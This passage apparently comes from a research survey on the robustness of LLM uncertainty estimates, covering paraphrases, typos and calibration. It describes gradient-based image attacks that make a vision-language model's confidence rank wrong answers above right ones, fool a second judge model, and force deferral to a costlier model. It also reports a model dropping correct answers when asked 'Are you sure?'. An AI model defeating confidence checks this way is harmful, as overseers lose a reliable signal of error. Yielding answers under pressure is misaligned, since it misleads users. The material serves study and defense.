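| Classifier on internal activity after the answer | 0.89 | 0.21 | 0.92 | 0.10 |

The model's stated confidence barely changed when the instruction did, but it also barely changed when the model gave a different answer. It was also badly calibrated on PopQA, with a calibration error of 0.61. The classifier uses the model's activity from before the answer begins, so its output can't change in response to the answer.

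Calibration scores can miss this problem. Xia and colleagues simulated questions whose difficulty d was spread evenly between 0 and 1, with each answer correct with probability 1 − d. A method that always reported 1 − d, regardless of the answer, still had a calibration error of 0.01 and ranked a correct answer above a wrong one 83% of the time. The sensitivity score can also mislead, since a method that reported 0 or 1 at random scored 0.18 in the same simulation. It is informative only when the method also scores high on stability across answers with the same meaning, as token probabilities did, at 0.92 or above.

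Rewording the question is a harder test, and the results are mixed. In *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025), the probabilities that small, older models gave to the answer options had an average correlation below 0.2 across paraphrases, except in one 7-billion-parameter model, where it exceeded 0.71. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) found that ordinary paraphrases had little effect on its probability-based estimates, but that changing the order of the evidence did affect them.

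Rewording can also make a model look too uncertain. *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) built sets of answer options meant to contain the right one 90% of the time. With a standard score, the share of sets containing the right option on medical exam questions rose from 89.4% to 99.2% when the questions were fully reworded. Sets that rarely miss the right option tend to include too many wrong ones. A score that takes paraphrases into account kept the share at 89.8%.

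Typos can make confidence less useful even if its average doesn't change. *Unsure but Certain* (2026) tested LLaDA, which generates text by gradually filling in masked words, on school mathematics problems. The probability that a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 0.666 to 0.633 with human typos and to 0.575 with swapped characters. A separate readout of the model's internal activity raised this probability to 0.781 on the problems with human typos, so that activity still contained information about likely errors that the model's confidence did not reflect.

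There is less evidence about agreement among sampled answers. Xia and colleagues left this measure out because their scores depend on comparing samples. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) argues that sampling repeatedly from one wording measures uncertainty about that wording rather than about the question's meaning. Spreading the samples over several paraphrases and making the sampling more random both improved calibration, but only the more random sampling lowered accuracy.

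### Should uncertainty match sensitivity?

If small changes to a question alter a model's answer, the model should be unsure about it. Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Sensitivity-Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models*, turn this into a score:

score(x) = S(x) − λH(x).

S is the average divergence between the model's predictions for the original question and for its altered versions, H is the predictive entropy, and λ sets the relative weight of the two. In their example, a model asked for the capital of France has a sensitivity S of 0.34 and an entropy H of 0.02. With λ = 1, the score is 0.34 − 0.02 = 0.32, which marks the model as unstable but confident. Their training method penalizes positive scores and any difference between the model's predictions for the original question and for its altered versions. Their system abstains when the score is above a threshold.

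The abstention rule has a serious flaw because it can let the system answer when the model is only guessing. Suppose a model gives each of four options a probability of 0.25, however the question is worded. Its sensitivity is zero and its entropy is 1.39, so the score is −1.39 and the system answers. The score detects instability that the model's uncertainty doesn't reflect, so it can miss a high risk of error.

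Hiremath and Hiremath also claim that the score limits the worst-case risk, but in their proof they replace the largest divergence with the average. If one rewording in 100 completely changes the prediction and the rest do nothing, the average total variation distance is 0.01 and the largest is 1. On question answering, their method ranked errors with an AUC of 0.741, compared with 0.658 for agreement among samples. But the first figure comes from a retrained model and the second from an ordinary one, and they don't name the models or the datasets in the experiments section.

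A model's uncertainty can help predict whether paraphrasing a question will change its answer. *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026) reports this for a medical model that answers questions about X-rays. After fine-tuning, paraphrasing changed 114 of the model's 861 answers, and entropy on the original question predicted which ones with an AUC of 0.823. Rejecting the most uncertain 20% of questions lowered the error rate from 8.6% to 3.3% and the share of answers that paraphrasing changed from 12.1% to 5.7%. These paraphrases were not chosen to keep entropy low, as an attacker's would be.

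### Newer models

Most of these attacks and rewording tests used models that are now old or small. Newer models can be fairly well calibrated on unaltered questions. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports calibration errors of 0.069 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.067 for GPT-5, compared with 0.053 for a human tester. Typos still make recent models less accurate. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), simulated keyboard errors lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy in thinking mode by an average of 14.7 percentage points. If the model's confidence stayed the same, the gap between its confidence and accuracy would shift towards overconfidence by the same amount.

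A follow-up question can affect a model's answers more than a typo. *Certainty robustness* (2026) tested models on 200 mathematics and reasoning questions, then followed up with "Are you sure?". The number of correct answers fell from 133 to 67 for GPT-5.2, but rose from 169 to 174 for Gemini 3 Pro and from 131 to 132 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Recent models can therefore differ widely in whether they keep their answers under pressure, though the test did not measure whether their confidence changes with the wording.

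### Gradient attacks through an image

Many language models also accept images, whose pixels can change by small amounts in any direction. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, used PGD with a max-norm budget of 8/255 to change a model's confidence without changing any character of its answer. They lowered confidence in right answers and raised it in wrong ones, as Galil and El-Yaniv had done with image classifiers.

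The experiment covered four open models with 2 to 12 billion parameters, three sets of questions about images, and seven confidence measures based on token probabilities or internal activity. Before the attack, the median AUC for ranking right answers above wrong ones was between 0.72 and 0.83. Afterwards it was at most 0.09 for every combination of model and question set, so wrong answers almost always received higher confidence than right ones. Only one of the 84 individual AUCs stayed above the chance level of 0.5, at 0.52.

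This attacker knows which answers are right. An attacker without that knowledge can lower high confidences and raise low ones, because confident answers are more often right. The researchers tried this on two measures, and the median AUC fell to between 0.29 and 0.44.

The attack can make a confidence check worse than having no check. The researchers set the check's threshold so that it accepted 10% of wrong answers on unaltered images. In the worst case, the attack made the check accept 84.8% of the wrong answers it had previously rejected. When the attack targeted the check directly, the accepted answers were less accurate than the model's answers as a whole in all 12 combinations of model and question set.

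Asking a second model to judge the answers helped only when the attacker had no access to that model. The second model's AUC averaged 0.655 on unaltered images and 0.571 on images made to attack the first model. It fell to 0.480 when the attacker could query the second model's scores, and to 0.287 when the attacker had access to its gradients. Training classifiers to resist the attack made them less informative on unaltered images. On one model, this training raised the AUC under attack from 0.061 to 0.385 but lowered the AUC on unaltered images from 0.865 to 0.629.

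Long answers gave some protection. With answers of up to about 90 tokens, the ranking by token probability still collapsed on all four models, but classifiers on internal activity stayed above chance on two of them, with AUCs of 0.58 to 0.62. The main results don't cover stated confidence or agreement among samples.

An attacker may also gain from lowering confidence. Some services send a question to a cheap model first and pass it to an expensive one if the cheap model is unsure. *Forced Deferral* (2026) describes a border that an attacker can add to any image to trigger this handoff. The attacker optimizes the border to flatten the cheap model's token probabilities while keeping their order, which lowers confidence without depending on how the service measures it.

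These attacks work best with access to the model's gradients. Khanmohammadi and colleagues found that their perturbations transferred poorly between models, and that saving the image as a low-quality JPEG reduced the range over which the perturbations could move confidence by between a quarter and two-thirds. *Adversarial Confusion Attack* (2025) raised the entropy of the next token in open models with a perturbation budget of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. On models not used to make the image, small changes multiplied entropy by only about 1.1, and even unlimited changes multiplied it by 1.65.
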